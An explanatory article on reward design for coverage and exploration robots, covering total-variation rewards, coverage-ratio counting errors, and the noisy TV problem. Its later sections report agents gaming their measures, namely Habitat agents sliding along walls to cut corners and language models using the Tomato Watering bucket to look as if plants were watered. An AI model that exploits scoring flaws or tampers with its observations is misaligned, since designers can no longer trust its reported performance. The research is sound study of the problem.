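The mower is 30 centimetres wide. If it overlaps an earlier track by 3 centimetres, it earns 0.9 per step instead of 1. If it follows the track's edge exactly or leaves a 3-centimetre gap, it earns 1. Steering is never exact, and only an error towards the old track immediately reduces the reward.

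The loss from leaving a gap comes later. One pixel on the mower's finest map is 3.75 centimetres, an eighth of the mower's width, so mowing a strip one pixel wide at full speed earns 0.125 per step, or 0.025 after the step penalty of 0.1. The mower travels 13 centimetres per step, so a strip 4 metres long takes about 31 steps and earns about 0.8 after the penalty. Driving eight steps, roughly a metre, over mown grass cancels that gain.

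Discounting gives the later loss even less weight. The mower takes two steps per second and has a discount factor of 0.99, so a loss five minutes ahead counts for about 0.2 per cent of its undiscounted value, while the extra reward for not overlapping counts in full.

### The total variation reward

To stop the mower from leaving strips, Jonnarth and colleagues added a reward term for keeping the covered area compact. It uses the total variation of the coverage map, a measure of how much boundary the map contains:

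V(x) = Σ √( |xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ|² + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ|² )

Here xᵢ,ⱼ is 1 if the pixel in row i and column j is covered and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all pixels. The formula compares each pixel with the one below it and the one to its right. A pixel adds 0 if it matches both, 1 if it differs from one of them and √2 if it differs from both. A covered block of 4 by 4 pixels in open ground has a total variation of 15.4, close to its perimeter of 16. A one-pixel hole inside the block removes 6 per cent of the covered area but raises the total variation by 22 per cent, to 18.8.

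The researchers tried two versions of the term. The global version charges the agent at every step for all the boundary on the map:

R = −λ × V(Cₜ) / √(covered area)

where Cₜ is the coverage map at step t and λ is a weight. Dividing by the square root of the area keeps the charge the same for a given shape at any size. A square with sides of length s has a boundary of 4s and an area of s², so the ratio is 4 whether the square is small or large.

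The incremental version pays only for the change since the last step:

R = −λ × (V(Cₜ) − V(Cₜ₋₁)) / (2 × v × Δt)

where v is the top speed and Δt the length of a step. The divisor is the most boundary that the mower can add in one step, which is an edge on each side of its track. With λ at 1, the value used for mowing, it is easy to work out what the mower earns per step at full speed on a straight track.

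| What the mower does | Area reward | Total variation reward | Step cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts a new track through open grass | 1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Mows right beside an old track | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mows near an old track but leaves a gap | 1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Fills a gap one pixel wide | 0.125 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.025 |

Mowing beside an old track removes one edge and adds another, so the boundary stays the same length. Leaving a gap adds two edges, and the mower immediately loses one point per step. Filling the gap removes two edges and earns slightly more than mowing fresh grass beside an old track. Without the new term, leaving the gap earned 0.9 and filling it earned 0.025.

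The incremental term rewards changes in a property of the map, so its undiscounted total depends only on the first and last maps, much as with potential-based shaping. Two mowers that finish the same lawn get the same total from it, whatever routes they took. The weight must still be chosen carefully, as the motionless mower showed, and a later section on score design covers this further.

### What the ablation found

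An ablation experiment removes one component of a system at a time to measure how much each contributes. Jonnarth and colleagues measured coverage after 1,500 seconds of mowing and after 1,000 seconds of exploring.

| Total variation terms | Mowing coverage | Exploration coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 91.5% |
| Incremental only | 97.8% | 93.0% |
| Incremental and global | 96.6% | 89.0% |

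The incremental total variation term cut the unmown share from 14.9 to 2.2 per cent. It helped exploration much less, which the researchers attribute to the lower total variation of exploration maps. An exploring robot registers everything within several metres, so it seldom leaves a thin strip between two passes. Adding the global term made both mowing and exploration worse, and exploration did worse than with no total variation term. The researchers explain that the global term changes little from step to step, so it acts much like a constant. They dropped it from their final reward.

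The paper's appendix shows one learned path with the incremental term and one without it, and the term reduces the small leftover patches. The effect on mowing is large, but the 1.5-point gain in exploration could be partly chance, because the table gives a single figure for each setting and no range across training runs. These figures measure coverage at a fixed time, so a mower at 85.1 per cent might have finished the lawn later.

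The mower that left more grass standing also received less area reward in those 1,500 seconds, because the undiscounted rewards add up to the area covered. By that total, it failed to learn good mowing rather than gaming its score. This is less clear for the discounted return, which training optimizes, because a mower that avoids overlap now and loses reward over the skipped strips many minutes later may get a higher return. In either case, the total variation term helps by applying the penalty as soon as the mower leaves the gap.

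### The last nine percentage points

Even with the better reward, the final part of a job can take as long as the rest. Jonnarth and colleagues report how long their exploring robot took to reach 90 and 99 per cent coverage (T90 and T99) on six maps.

| Map | T90 (seconds) | T99 (seconds) | Time for the last nine points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 89 | 101 | 12 |
| Corridor | 98 | 128 | 30 |
| Corner | 80 | 291 | 211 |
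| Rooms | 82 | 99 | 17 |
| Combination 1 | 87 | 93 | 6 |
| Combination 2 | 120 | 349 | 229 |
| Total | 556 | 1,061 | 505 |

On the Corner map, the robot needed less than a second for each of the first 90 percentage points and about 23 seconds for each of the next nine. Corner and Combination 2, which has complex rooms and tight spaces, account for 440 of the 505 seconds. The last nine points took little time on the other four maps. Setting a target of 90 per cent therefore saves most of the running time on Corner but little time on those four maps.

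The delay on the Corner map is largely due to the map itself. The comparison included three hand-designed planners that head for the frontier between known and unknown space and do not learn from a reward. They took 160 to 216 seconds over the same nine points, about as long as the learned robot.

Which method looks best can also depend on the coverage level at which time is measured. On the lawn-mowing maps, the learned mower reached 90 per cent coverage in a total of 310 minutes, while a route planner that had the complete map in advance took 325. But the planner took less time to reach 99 per cent, 361 minutes against 409. A table of T90 alone would have hidden the learned mower's slower progress over the harder ground that remained.

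### Later work with and without the new term

Jonnarth, Johansson and Felsberg (2024) later took the total variation reward from simulation to a real robot in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Online Coverage Path Planning*. They kept only the incremental version of the reward, along with the rule that ends an episode after 1,000 steps without covering new ground. The robot drove around an indoor space with simulated obstacles and a simulated sensor. The paper says the earlier work found the term necessary, but the ablation supports only the weaker claim that a mower trained with the term covers much more ground in the same time.

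Not all work on exploration includes this term. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025), which compares several rewards for robots that explore with cameras, defines its coverage reward as the area seen now minus the area seen before. Leaving the term out probably makes little difference, since it added little to exploration in the ablation.

The sponge-wiping study of March 2026 applies the incremental term to a flattened map of an object's surface. It includes no run without the term, so it provides no new evidence on how much the term helps. The study compares the learned wiping paths on ten bowl-shaped objects with those of three other methods: a fixed zigzag, a fixed spiral, and SPONGE, an earlier system that predicts where a sponge will touch and then plans a short route.

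| Method | Total path length | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | 7.54 m | 95.5% |
| SPONGE | 9.57 m | 94.2% |
| Zigzag | 9.12 m | 95.9% |
| Spiral | 7.94 m | 95.3% |

The averages here are calculated from the study's results for each object. The study gives the spiral's average as 87.0 per cent, which does not match those results, and claims that the learned agent covers much more of the surface than the spiral. On the corrected figures, all four methods cover about the same share of the surface, and the learned agent's advantage is a shorter path.

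The learned agent's coverage also appears to reflect the targets. Its ten results are all whole or half percentages, from 90.0 to 99.0, as one would expect if each run ended when it reached a preset level. The other methods' results are mostly less round. On one object the learned agent covered 91.0 per cent with a path of 1.11 metres, while the spiral covered 97.7 per cent with 0.72 metres, so low coverage does not always mean that the remaining surface would have taken a long path to reach.

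### No reward for crossing covered ground

An agent may also skip an area even when visiting it would raise the agent's total. Suppose the closet example had no penalty for steps. Visiting the closet would then add 5 to the total, but the robot would earn nothing on the 20 steps that lead there, so a learner would get no sign that it was on the right track. If the route is a corridor where only one of four moves leads onward at each step, a learner that moves at random makes 20 correct moves in a row about once in a trillion attempts.

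The same gap in the reward holds back the agent that Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe, which explores only half of a large building. Their remedy, smooth coverage, combines the coverage reward with the 1/√n novelty reward:

r = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1/√nᵢ

where A is the set of regions the agent sees at the current step, |A| is the number of regions in it and nᵢ is the number of times the agent has seen region i so far. The reward is the average of 1/√n over everything in view. Suppose the agent has seen its present room 100 times, the hall outside 25 times and the entrance to the other half 4 times. Looking at these places pays 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and a completely new region pays 1, so the reward rises along the way out. Under the plain coverage reward, the agent would earn nothing until it saw the new region.

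One drawback of the smooth version is that an agent can collect reward from the same view repeatedly, whereas a plain coverage reward adds up to the area seen. Staring at one view for 100 steps earns a total reward of about 18.6, compared with 100 for a new view at every step. Because the formula takes an average, a glimpse of one new region earns the same reward as a view of a whole new hall.

Smooth coverage did better than plain coverage in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' tests, but many of the margins are small. In small homes and offices, switching from plain to smooth coverage raised the score for landmarks visited from 0.57 to 0.60 of the best oracle's, but lowered accuracy at identifying where a photograph was taken from 0.43 to 0.41. In the large buildings, where the missing signal should matter most, the landmark score rose from 0.34 to 0.35, with a spread of ±0.07, and the score for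 predicting unseen places stayed at 0.44.

Another of their experiments gives better support. They trained agents on 10, 20 and 40 buildings as well as on the full training set. Agents with novelty or smooth coverage rewards kept improving as the number of buildings grew, while agents with the plain reward soon stopped improving. The researchers attribute the difference to the smoother rewards.

Smooth coverage did not fully solve the problem. In the large buildings, the smooth-coverage agent visited 52 per cent as much area as the best oracle, while the novelty agent visited 62 per cent as much. In one building with a narrow corridor in the middle, only the novelty agent crossed the corridor and explored both sides.

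### Stopping early as the right answer

A robot can be right to skip an area, because the time and energy needed to cover the last few cells can outweigh the benefit. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Coverage Path Planning with Implicit Cellular Decomposition*, Heydari, Saha and Ganapathy (2021) treat coverage as an optimal stopping problem, the problem of choosing when to end a process that gains value but uses more resources as it continues.

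Their robot does not know the building and has noisy sensors, so it can never be certain how much it has covered. Let C be the percentage covered when the robot stops, η the percentage the designer wants and τ the number of steps taken. The aim is to

minimise E[τ], subject to P(C > η) ≥ α

In words, the robot should finish as soon as possible on average while passing the desired coverage with a probability of at least α. Heydari and colleagues note that for any α there is a price per step, λ, that turns this into a problem with a single score:

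maximise P(C > η) − λ × E[τ]

At each step the robot compares stopping with moving on. Let μ stand for everything it believes about the map, its position and its coverage so far, and F(μ) for the probability that it has already passed the target. The value of its situation is then

V(μ) = max{ F(μ), −λ + E[V(μ′)] }

where μ′ is what it will believe after one more step. It should stop when F(μ) is the larger of the two. For example, suppose a robot is 80 per cent sure that it has passed the target and expects 25 more steps to raise this to 99 per cent. The gain is 0.19. At a price of 0.01 per step the extra steps cost 0.25 and the robot should stop, but at 0.005 they cost 0.125 and it should go on. If the designer sets a maximum number of steps, that limit can represent the battery.

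In this formulation, stopping at 95 per cent is the correct solution if the target and the penalty per step reflect what the designer wants. But the formulation ignores which cells the robot leaves uncovered. Suppose the robot knows it has covered the 95-cell room. If the target is 90 per cent, F is already 1 and covering the closet adds nothing. If the target is 97 per cent, F is 0 until the robot has covered three closet cells, which takes 23 steps. The trip is then worthwhile if the penalty per step is below 1/23, or about 0.043, and covering the last two cells adds nothing.

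Heydari and colleagues trained their agents with a simpler reward. Because F depends on an unknown building, they replaced the change in F with +1 for entering a new cell and -0.5 for entering a covered one. Their theory describes a robot that weighs the value of continuing, but the trained agents had no action for stopping. The designers decided beforehand that an episode would end when the agent reached the coverage target, which was 90 per cent in all their simulations, or ran out of steps.

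In six grid worlds, the learned agent had an overlap, or share of repeated coverage, of 9 to 11 per cent by the time it reached the target, compared with 16 to 42 per cent for five earlier methods. The comparison ends before the last tenth of the floor, and on Jonnarth and colleagues' harder maps the last part took most of the time. The experiments did not test whether the learned agent keeps its lead in these hard areas.

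### When skipping is gaming

Whether a robot that skips the closet has gamed its score depends on why it did so and on what the designer would accept. Comparing its score with that of a simple hand-written policy that covers everything can help show why. If the robot can stop without penalty and each step carries a penalty of 0.1, a complete run scores 2.5 more than one that skips the closet. A trained robot that skips it has failed to learn the better policy, perhaps because it earned nothing on the way there. With a penalty of 0.3 per step, the incomplete run scores 2.5 more, so the robot has found the better policy under its reward.

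In that case, whether skipping the closet is metric gaming depends on whether the designer would accept the trade-off. At a step cost of 0.3, 25 steps cancel the reward for 7.5 new cells. If the designer chose that figure because the battery is small, or because the owner wants the robot out of the way by evening, the robot is making the trade-off they asked for. But designers often add a step cost only to encourage speed, as Jonnarth and colleagues did. If nobody considered the closet when setting the figure, and the owner expects it to be clean, the robot is gaming the metric by raising its score at the expense of the intended goal.

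Whether an area can acceptably be left out also depends on the job. A farmer may not mind an uncut strip at the edge of a field, but a search robot that skips the 5 per cent of a building that is hardest to enter may miss the person it is looking for. The sponge study lists disinfection among its possible uses, where a 95 per cent coverage target would need a medical reason as well as a saving in time.

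Suppose two robots clean the same 100-cell floor on 20 nights, each with a coverage ratio of 95 per cent every night. The first misses a different 5 cells each night, so it misses each cell only once over the 20 nights. The second always misses the same 5 cells, which make up the closet. An owner who is happy with the first robot could reasonably object to the second, although their scores are identical. The designer could lower the step penalty, increase the reward for cells in the closet, or score the robot on its worst-covered region. A later section examines the last option.

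## Scores that depend on the grid, the map and the sensors

In the example of the room and the closet, a coverage ratio of 95 per cent meant that the robot had covered 95 cells out of 100. In practice, a program calculates the ratio from a grid, a map and sensor readings, and an error in any of them can raise the score without the robot cleaning any more of the floor. Trained agents have exploited some of these errors, but for others the only evidence that an agent could do so comes from how the score is calculated.

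### Cell size and the counting rule

Suppose a cleaning robot with a brush 0.3 metres wide drives in a straight line across ten cells, each 1 metre square. It sweeps 10 × 0.3 = 3 square metres. If the score counts a cell as soon as the brush touches it, the robot gets credit for 10 square metres, more than three times what it swept.

A robot that learns from this score has no reason to sweep the rest. In a 10-by-10-metre room, it can drive along the line between two rows of cells, so the brush reaches 15 centimetres into each row and touches 20 cells in one pass. Five such passes touch all 100 cells. The table compares this route with two others under three counting rules and omits the short moves between passes.

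| Route | Floor swept | Ratio if any part of a cell counts | Ratio if the centre must be swept | Ratio if the whole cell must be swept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 passes along the lines between rows | 15% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 passes through the middle of the rows | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 34 passes side by side | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a cell counts as covered when the robot sweeps any part of it, a robot that is penalised for each step does best with five passes, because 34 passes earn the same coverage reward for nearly seven times the distance. If the robot has to sweep the cell's centre, it does best with ten. The strictest rule, which requires the robot to sweep the whole cell, removes the incentive to leave floor unswept. But it also makes learning harder, because a robot that starts at one wall earns no coverage reward until its fourth pass completes a row of cells.

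Smaller cells reduce the error under all three rules. On the 3.75-centimetre grid that Jonnarth and colleagues used, a straight track of their mower touches eight rows of cells, or nine if it is slightly out of line with the grid. Counting every touched cell would overstate the mown area by at most 12.5 per cent, compared with 233 per cent on the 1-metre grid. The drawback is that each square metre needs about 711 cells.

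To keep the computation manageable, their agent sees the fine grid only in a square of 1.2 metres around it. Three wider maps have progressively larger cells, up to 2.4 metres across. On these maps, a cell counts as frontier if it contains even one uncovered point next to covered ground. Here the rule does no harm, because it errs by overstating the work left. For example, a single missed strip keeps a whole 2.4-metre cell marked as frontier.

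A designer can also make the cells small enough that one visit always covers a whole cell. The route planner that Jonnarth and colleagues compared with their learned mower uses cells with sides of √2 × r, where r is the robot's radius. For a radius of 15 centimetres, the side is 21 centimetres and the diagonal is 30, the same as the robot's width, so a round robot at the centre reaches all four corners. But the passes are then 21 centimetres apart and each overlaps the last by 29 per cent, so the planner drives about 41 per cent further than it would with passes side by side. The researchers say the grid is a likely reason for the planner's slower times, so part of the learned mower's advantage over it may come from the choice of cells.

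Sensor readings also affect what counts as explored or free. Ramakrishnan and colleagues build their map from depth images, which give the distance to whatever each pixel shows. A single reading inside a cell of 10 by 10 centimetres is enough to mark the whole cell as seen. In the larger buildings, a cell also counts as free if every reading in it is less than half a metre high, so a low coffee table can pass for open floor.

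Neither study reports an agent that learned to exploit a counting rule. The five-pass route follows from the formula, which will reward any learner that tries it.

### The choice of denominator

Suppose a house has two rooms of 100 cells each, and the robot cleans the first without sensing any of the second. Its true coverage ratio is 50 per cent. If the program divides by the area discovered so far, the ratio is 100 per cent, because the second room is not yet on the map. Sensing the second room through the doorway could add 100 uncleaned cells to the map and halve the score.

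In general, let C be the number of cells covered so far and D the number discovered. A step that covers a new cells and discovers b raises the ratio only if

(C + a) / (D + b) > C / D, which is the same as a / b > C / D

When a robot has covered 90 per cent of the cells it has discovered, a step that covers one new cell lowers the score if it also discovers two. A robot with a long-range sensor may discover dozens of cells for each one it covers, so its score falls whenever it enters new surroundings. A robot that cleans both rooms also ends at 100 per cent, but it needs about twice as many steps. If each step is penalised, the robot scores higher by staying in the first room.

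A robot can also shrink the denominator by mistaking free cells for obstacles. If it has covered 190 of 200 free cells and its map wrongly shows the other 10 as obstacles, its coverage ratio rises from 95 to 100 per cent.

A score avoids this problem if its denominator is fixed before the run or if it has no denominator. The area reward that Jonnarth and colleagues used does not depend on how much ground the mower has discovered, so discovering more never reduces the reward it has accumulated. Their coverage targets refer to simulated maps. When they generate these maps at random, they leave out any obstacle within 60 centimetres of a wall or another obstacle, so that the mower can reach all of the free space.

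Ramakrishnan and colleagues run three oracles, which take the shortest paths to random locations, to landmarks or to objects, and divide the agent's score by the best oracle's score in each episode. The agent cannot change the oracle's score, but the result is no longer the share of the building that the agent has seen. If the best oracle sees 60 per cent of a building in the time allowed and the agent sees 45 per cent, the agent scores 0.75 with more than half the building unseen.

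The two-room exploit is also a deduction. It is most likely to matter outside simulation, where the true size of the area may be unknown, leaving the robot's own map as the only available denominator.

### Errors in the robot's own map

A physical robot has to estimate its position, and it marks cells as covered based on that estimate. Suppose a robot with a 30-centimetre brush drives along the same 10-metre strip twice, and its estimate shifts sideways by 30 centimetres between the passes. The map then shows two adjacent strips covering 6 square metres, although the robot swept the same 3 square metres twice. A first-visit reward counts both strips. The opposite error leaves a real gap between two passes that touch on the map.

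*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) checked a small wheeled robot's position estimates with a measuring tape in 45 tests. Estimates based on wheel rotation and motion sensors were off by about 40 centimetres on average. With a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser, the error was about 7 centimetres and did not build up over long runs. For a brush 30 centimetres wide, a 40-centimetre error can make an entire repeat pass look new, while a 7-centimetre error affects about a quarter of the width.

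Ramakrishnan and colleagues simulated this kind of drift by adding a random error, up to 15 per cent of the move, to each reading of the agent's movement. The agent added up these readings to estimate where it was. In the larger buildings, the agent turned 10 degrees at a time, so each reading of a turn could be wrong by up to 1.5 degrees. After 100 turns, these errors typically add up to about 8 degrees, which shifts a wall 5 metres away by about 70 centimetres on the map.

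When the researchers trained agents under these conditions, they computed the coverage reward from the drifting map. In principle, an agent could have earned reward by turning on the spot until familiar walls appeared in new places, but it would probably have explored less. The coverage agent held up well, while most of the other learned methods explored less effectively than when trained without noise. This gives no sign that the coverage agent exploited the drift, although the researchers did not design the experiment to look for that.

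Jonnarth and colleagues also trained and tested their mower with noise.

| Error in position | Error in heading | Error in lidar distance | Time to 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.05 radians (3°) | 5 cm | 409 minutes |
| 2 cm | 0.1 radians (6°) | 10 cm | 486 minutes |
| 5 cm | 0.2 radians (11°) | 20 cm | 434 minutes |

The errors are standard deviations, a measure of their typical size. The mower was slower at both higher noise levels but faster at the highest level than at the middle one, so chance probably accounts for some of the differences. This is a milder test than one with drift, because the researchers assume the robot's position is known to within a certain level of noise.

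Errors about which cells are free mostly reduce the area agents visit rather than give them unearned credit. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared each method on maps built from depth images and on true maps taken from the simulator. With a true map, a hand-designed frontier planner visited 75 per cent as much area as the best oracle, but with a map built from depth images it visited only 58 per cent as much. The learned coverage agent, which had trained on maps with these errors, visited 51 per cent as much as the oracle with a true map and 52 per cent with a depth-based one.

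Some of the buildings in these tests include gardens, porches and swimming pools, and a reward for observed area could lead a robot to favour these places even if its owner only wants a map of the house. A robot with a sensor range of 7 metres that looks out over a lawn may register a half-circle of 77 square metres, several times the area of a bedroom. The researchers do not report agents that did this. They do report that the frontier planner got stuck in outdoor areas and near defects in the scans because its map was wrong there, but this is a failure rather than gaming, since it lowers the planner's score. The planner picks a point on one of the three longest frontiers and gives up on it after more than two failed attempts to plan a route, or after 200 steps. Since a run lasts 500 steps, one bad target can use up 40 per cent of it.

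### Sliding along walls in a simulator

The best evidence that trained agents exploit flaws in measurement comes from Habitat, a simulator in which agents move through scans of real buildings. Kadian and colleagues trained nine agents in Habitat to reach a point given by its distance and direction. An agent succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the point. The researchers also scored the agents on SPL (success weighted by path length), which for each run is

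SPL = S × L* / max(L, L*)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, L* is the length of the shortest path and L is the length of the agent's path. A successful run of 12.5 metres scores 0.8 if the shortest path is 10 metres.

In Habitat's standard settings, an agent that hits a wall slides along it, while the real robot stops as soon as its bumper touches something. Sliding saves the agent the steps it would otherwise need to turn away. It can also make the path look shorter, because Habitat measures each step as a straight line between its start and end points. If a 25-centimetre move takes the agent 10 centimetres along one side of a right-angled corner and 15 along the other, the simulator records about 18 centimetres, and the straight line runs through the wall. The trained agents used this to cut corners through space that no robot could enter.

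This is metric gaming by the test used so far, because the agents scored at least as well as ones that steered around obstacles, and no designer wants a robot that plans to scrape along walls. Kadian and colleagues mention two similar cases from other simulators. Creatures evolved for locomotion grew tall and fell over instead of learning to walk, and agents playing hide-and-seek "surfed" on top of obstacles by exploiting flaws in the physics engine.

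To test how well simulated scores predicted real ones, the researchers set up cardboard obstacles in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres and scanned it into Habitat. They then ran the nine agents on the same routes in the simulator and on a real robot, 810 runs in all. All but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between the two success rates was 0.18, where 1 would mean that the simulator perfectly predicted the differences between agents and 0 that it did not predict them at all.

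The researchers then searched for the simulator settings that best matched the real results. The best match had sliding switched off and no random error in the agent's movements. The original settings had no movement error either, so sliding was the only difference between the two. Switching it off raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844 and for SPL from 0.603 to 0.875. The simulator ranked 5 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order by SPL, down from 9. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the simulator predicts real results, because the researchers chose the settings to fit the same nine agents.

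The paper's results do not clearly support its statement that policies which rely on sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world. The three agents trained with sliding reached an SPL of 0.58 to 0.64 on the real robot, while the six trained without it ranged from 0.33 to 0.74 and averaged 0.55. Those six had also trained with random movement errors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sliding, but it does show that agents trained with sliding could still work in this room.

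The effect is clearer in the simulated homes and offices, which are more cluttered. When the researchers switched sliding off there, the average SPL of the three agents trained with sliding fell from 0.61 to 0.34. The average for the other six also fell, from 0.63 to 0.46, because the task is harder for any agent when a collision stops it.

### Sliding in later research

*What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) showed that sliding, still Habitat's default setting that year, had distorted a comparison between methods. In image goal navigation, an agent receives a photograph and has to find the place where it was taken. FGPrompt, a small neural network, had reached a success rate of 92 per cent. DEBiT, a larger system first trained to judge the relative position of two images, had reached 94 per cent. FGPrompt's published code had sliding switched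 on, while DEBiT's had it switched off, so the small gap between their scores was not good evidence that the extra training was hardly needed.

Monaci and colleagues retrained both designs under the same conditions and measured their success rates with and without sliding.

| Training | Test | Small network (FGPrompt design) | Pre-trained network (DEBiT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding | With sliding | 83.6% | 90.5% |
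| With sliding | Without sliding | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| With sliding, then without | Without sliding | 65.7% | 79.6% |
| Without sliding | Without sliding | 31.7% | 81.7% |

Both agents trained with sliding lost about 30 points when tested without it. They mostly failed by running out of time far from the goal, stuck against obstacles. They had learned to drive into walls because the reward adds points for every metre of progress towards the goal and subtracts 0.01 per step, but has no penalty for collisions. An agent that meets a wall at an angle of 30 degrees can slide forward about 22 centimetres in one step. Turning parallel to the wall would take three steps of 10 degrees each and bring no progress.

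The last row shows that exploitation is only part of the explanation. In the test without sliding, the small network did worse if it had trained without sliding than if it had trained with it. Sliding had also made the task easier to learn. The researchers suggest that an agent that keeps getting stuck seldom reaches the last few metres of a route, so it rarely sees the goal and gets little practice at recognising it. The small network did best in this test when it trained first with sliding and then without it. The pre-trained network did slightly better when it never trained with sliding.

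These experiments concern navigation to a goal, but an exploring agent would benefit from the same flaw, since it sees more of a building in a given number of steps if it never gets stuck. A collision penalty reduces the incentive to exploit the flaw. Jonnarth and colleagues used a penalty equal to the reward for ten steps at full speed over new ground. Their trained mower still touched something every 30 to 50 metres, though nearly all the contacts were glancing.

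### Tampering with the measurement

The agents in Habitat exploited an existing error in the simulator. An agent may also be able to introduce an error, for example by blocking a sensor or changing the record used to compute the score. Researchers call this reward tampering. Leike and colleagues treat both behaviors as forms of the same problem. In Tomato Watering, one of their gridworlds, an agent can introduce an error.

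In Tomato Watering, the agent waters plants by stepping on them, and watered plants gradually dry out. The observed reward depends on how many plants look watered to the agent, while the hidden reward depends on how many really are. One tile puts a bucket over the agent's head. As long as the agent stands there, every plant looks watered, so the observed reward is at its maximum while the plants dry out. This is similar to the hypothetical cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess, but an agent in this gridworld can actually carry out the trick.

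Leike and colleagues report that two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to collect the visible reward quite well but performed poorly on the hidden reward in gridworlds where the two differ, including Tomato Watering. They consider this unsurprising because neither algorithm has a mechanism for dealing with a faulty reward.

In the part of their study that involved no training, Çağatan and Zhao ran four language models on Tomato Watering, with the same short prompt and 50-step episodes as in Boat Race.

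| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 9.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 | 7.08 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 | 4.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | 0 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 | |

The two rewards differ only when plants look watered but are not, so the last column measures how much a model gained from the bucket. GPT-5-mini gained the most. An agent that watered the plants as well as possible and never used the bucket would score about 15 on both measures. GPT-5-mini came close to that in observed reward with less than a quarter of the watering. It was also far below the 55 or so available to an agent that makes full use of the bucket, so it did not settle on the trick. (The maximums are the researchers' rough estimates from the original gridworlds.)

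Qwen3-235B-Instruct gained nothing from the bucket and had the highest hidden reward of the four, though that reward was only a third of the estimated maximum. Its matching scores therefore show that it did not game the measure, but they don't show that it was good at watering.

The other three models' reasons for using the bucket are less clear. Çağatan and Zhao fairly describe the gaps as "consistent with exploiting the observation channel", but the models had to guess the goal here too, and one could have stepped on the tile by mistake. The researchers found such a mistake in another gridworld, where some tiles can shut the agent down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook one of these tiles for an object to collect and walked into it. After the shutdown, it concluded that it must have picked the object up. Walking into the tile earned it a high hidden reward for not resisting interruption, although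 it had not understood what the tile did.

Training on the observed reward would be a better test of whether models learn to seek the bucket. The researchers trained smaller models on four of the other gridworlds, but not on Tomato Watering. The evidence of learned tampering in this environment therefore comes from the older algorithms.

None of the coverage and exploration studies cited here reports a robot that altered its own grid or map to raise its score, but their agents had little opportunity to do so. The mower that Jonnarth and colleagues trained chooses only its speed and rate of turning, and the agents that Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained can only move forward or turn. Separate code keeps the map and computes the reward, and the agents can affect both only through where they go and what their sensors pick up. The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence about how a robot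 that can edit its own map would behave. If such a robot could relabel a closet as an obstacle, it could reach full coverage without covering the closet.

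## Novelty rewards that noise can keep paying

Rewarding an agent for novelty can fail to make it explore, because some things stay new however long the agent looks at them. Static on a television screen never repeats, so the agent can get more reward by sitting in front of it than by exploring the building. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

### Prediction error and visit counts

A program computes an intrinsic reward from the agent's own experience rather than from a task. Designers often add it to the task reward when the task alone gives too little guidance, as in a maze that rewards the agent only at the exit. The two main kinds are curiosity rewards for prediction error and novelty rewards for reaching rarely seen states.

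For a prediction-error reward, the program trains a model to predict the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward as the surprisal,

r = −log p( φ(x′) | x, a )

where x is the current observation, a the action, x′ the next observation and φ(x′) a summary of x′ in the form of a list of numbers called features. If the model gave the outcome a probability of 1/2, the reward is 1 bit (using logarithms to base 2). At a probability of 1/1,000 it is about 10 bits, and a certain outcome earns nothing. In practice they use the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. As the model learns a room, the room pays less, and the agent has a reason to move on.

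A count-based reward gives an agent 1/√N on its Nth visit to a state, but exact counts are of little use for camera images, which seldom repeat pixel for pixel. Some programs therefore estimate a pseudo-count from how much a predictor raises the probability it assigns to an image after training on that image once more.

### Why noise keeps paying

Suppose a television shows one of K pictures at each step, all equally likely. The best possible model gives each picture a probability of 1/K, so the agent receives a reward of log K at every step, however long the model has trained. With eight pictures, the reward is 3 bits per step.

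Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove a general version of this. For an ideal predictor, the average surprisal splits into two parts:

average surprisal = information gained about the environment + entropy of the noise

Only the first part shrinks as the agent learns how its environment works. If a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked and its state never changes, the agent gets 1 bit of reward the first time it tries the door and nothing afterwards. It gets 300 bits from the television over 100 steps, but none of them contain information about the building.

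Squared error has the same flaw. If a screen has 200 pixels and each turns black (0) or white (1) at random, the best prediction is grey (0.5) everywhere. The distance between this prediction and the picture is √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, at every step.

Count-based rewards fail on random noise because every view counts as a first visit, so N never grows. 100 visits to a recognisable state earn about 18.6 in total, while 100 views of noise earn 100. Over 10,000 steps, the totals are about 199 and 10,000. The screen with 200 pixels has 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns, a number with 61 digits, so the agent will never see the same one twice. Counting positions instead of images avoids this problem, since an agent watching television stays in the same cell, but then the agent gets no reward for anything it discovers without moving.

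A novelty reward can also favour noise when the observations do repeat. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with a display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display switched off. The display responds to two buttons with a digit and a random colour. The agent already knows how the display works, so it learns nothing by playing with it.

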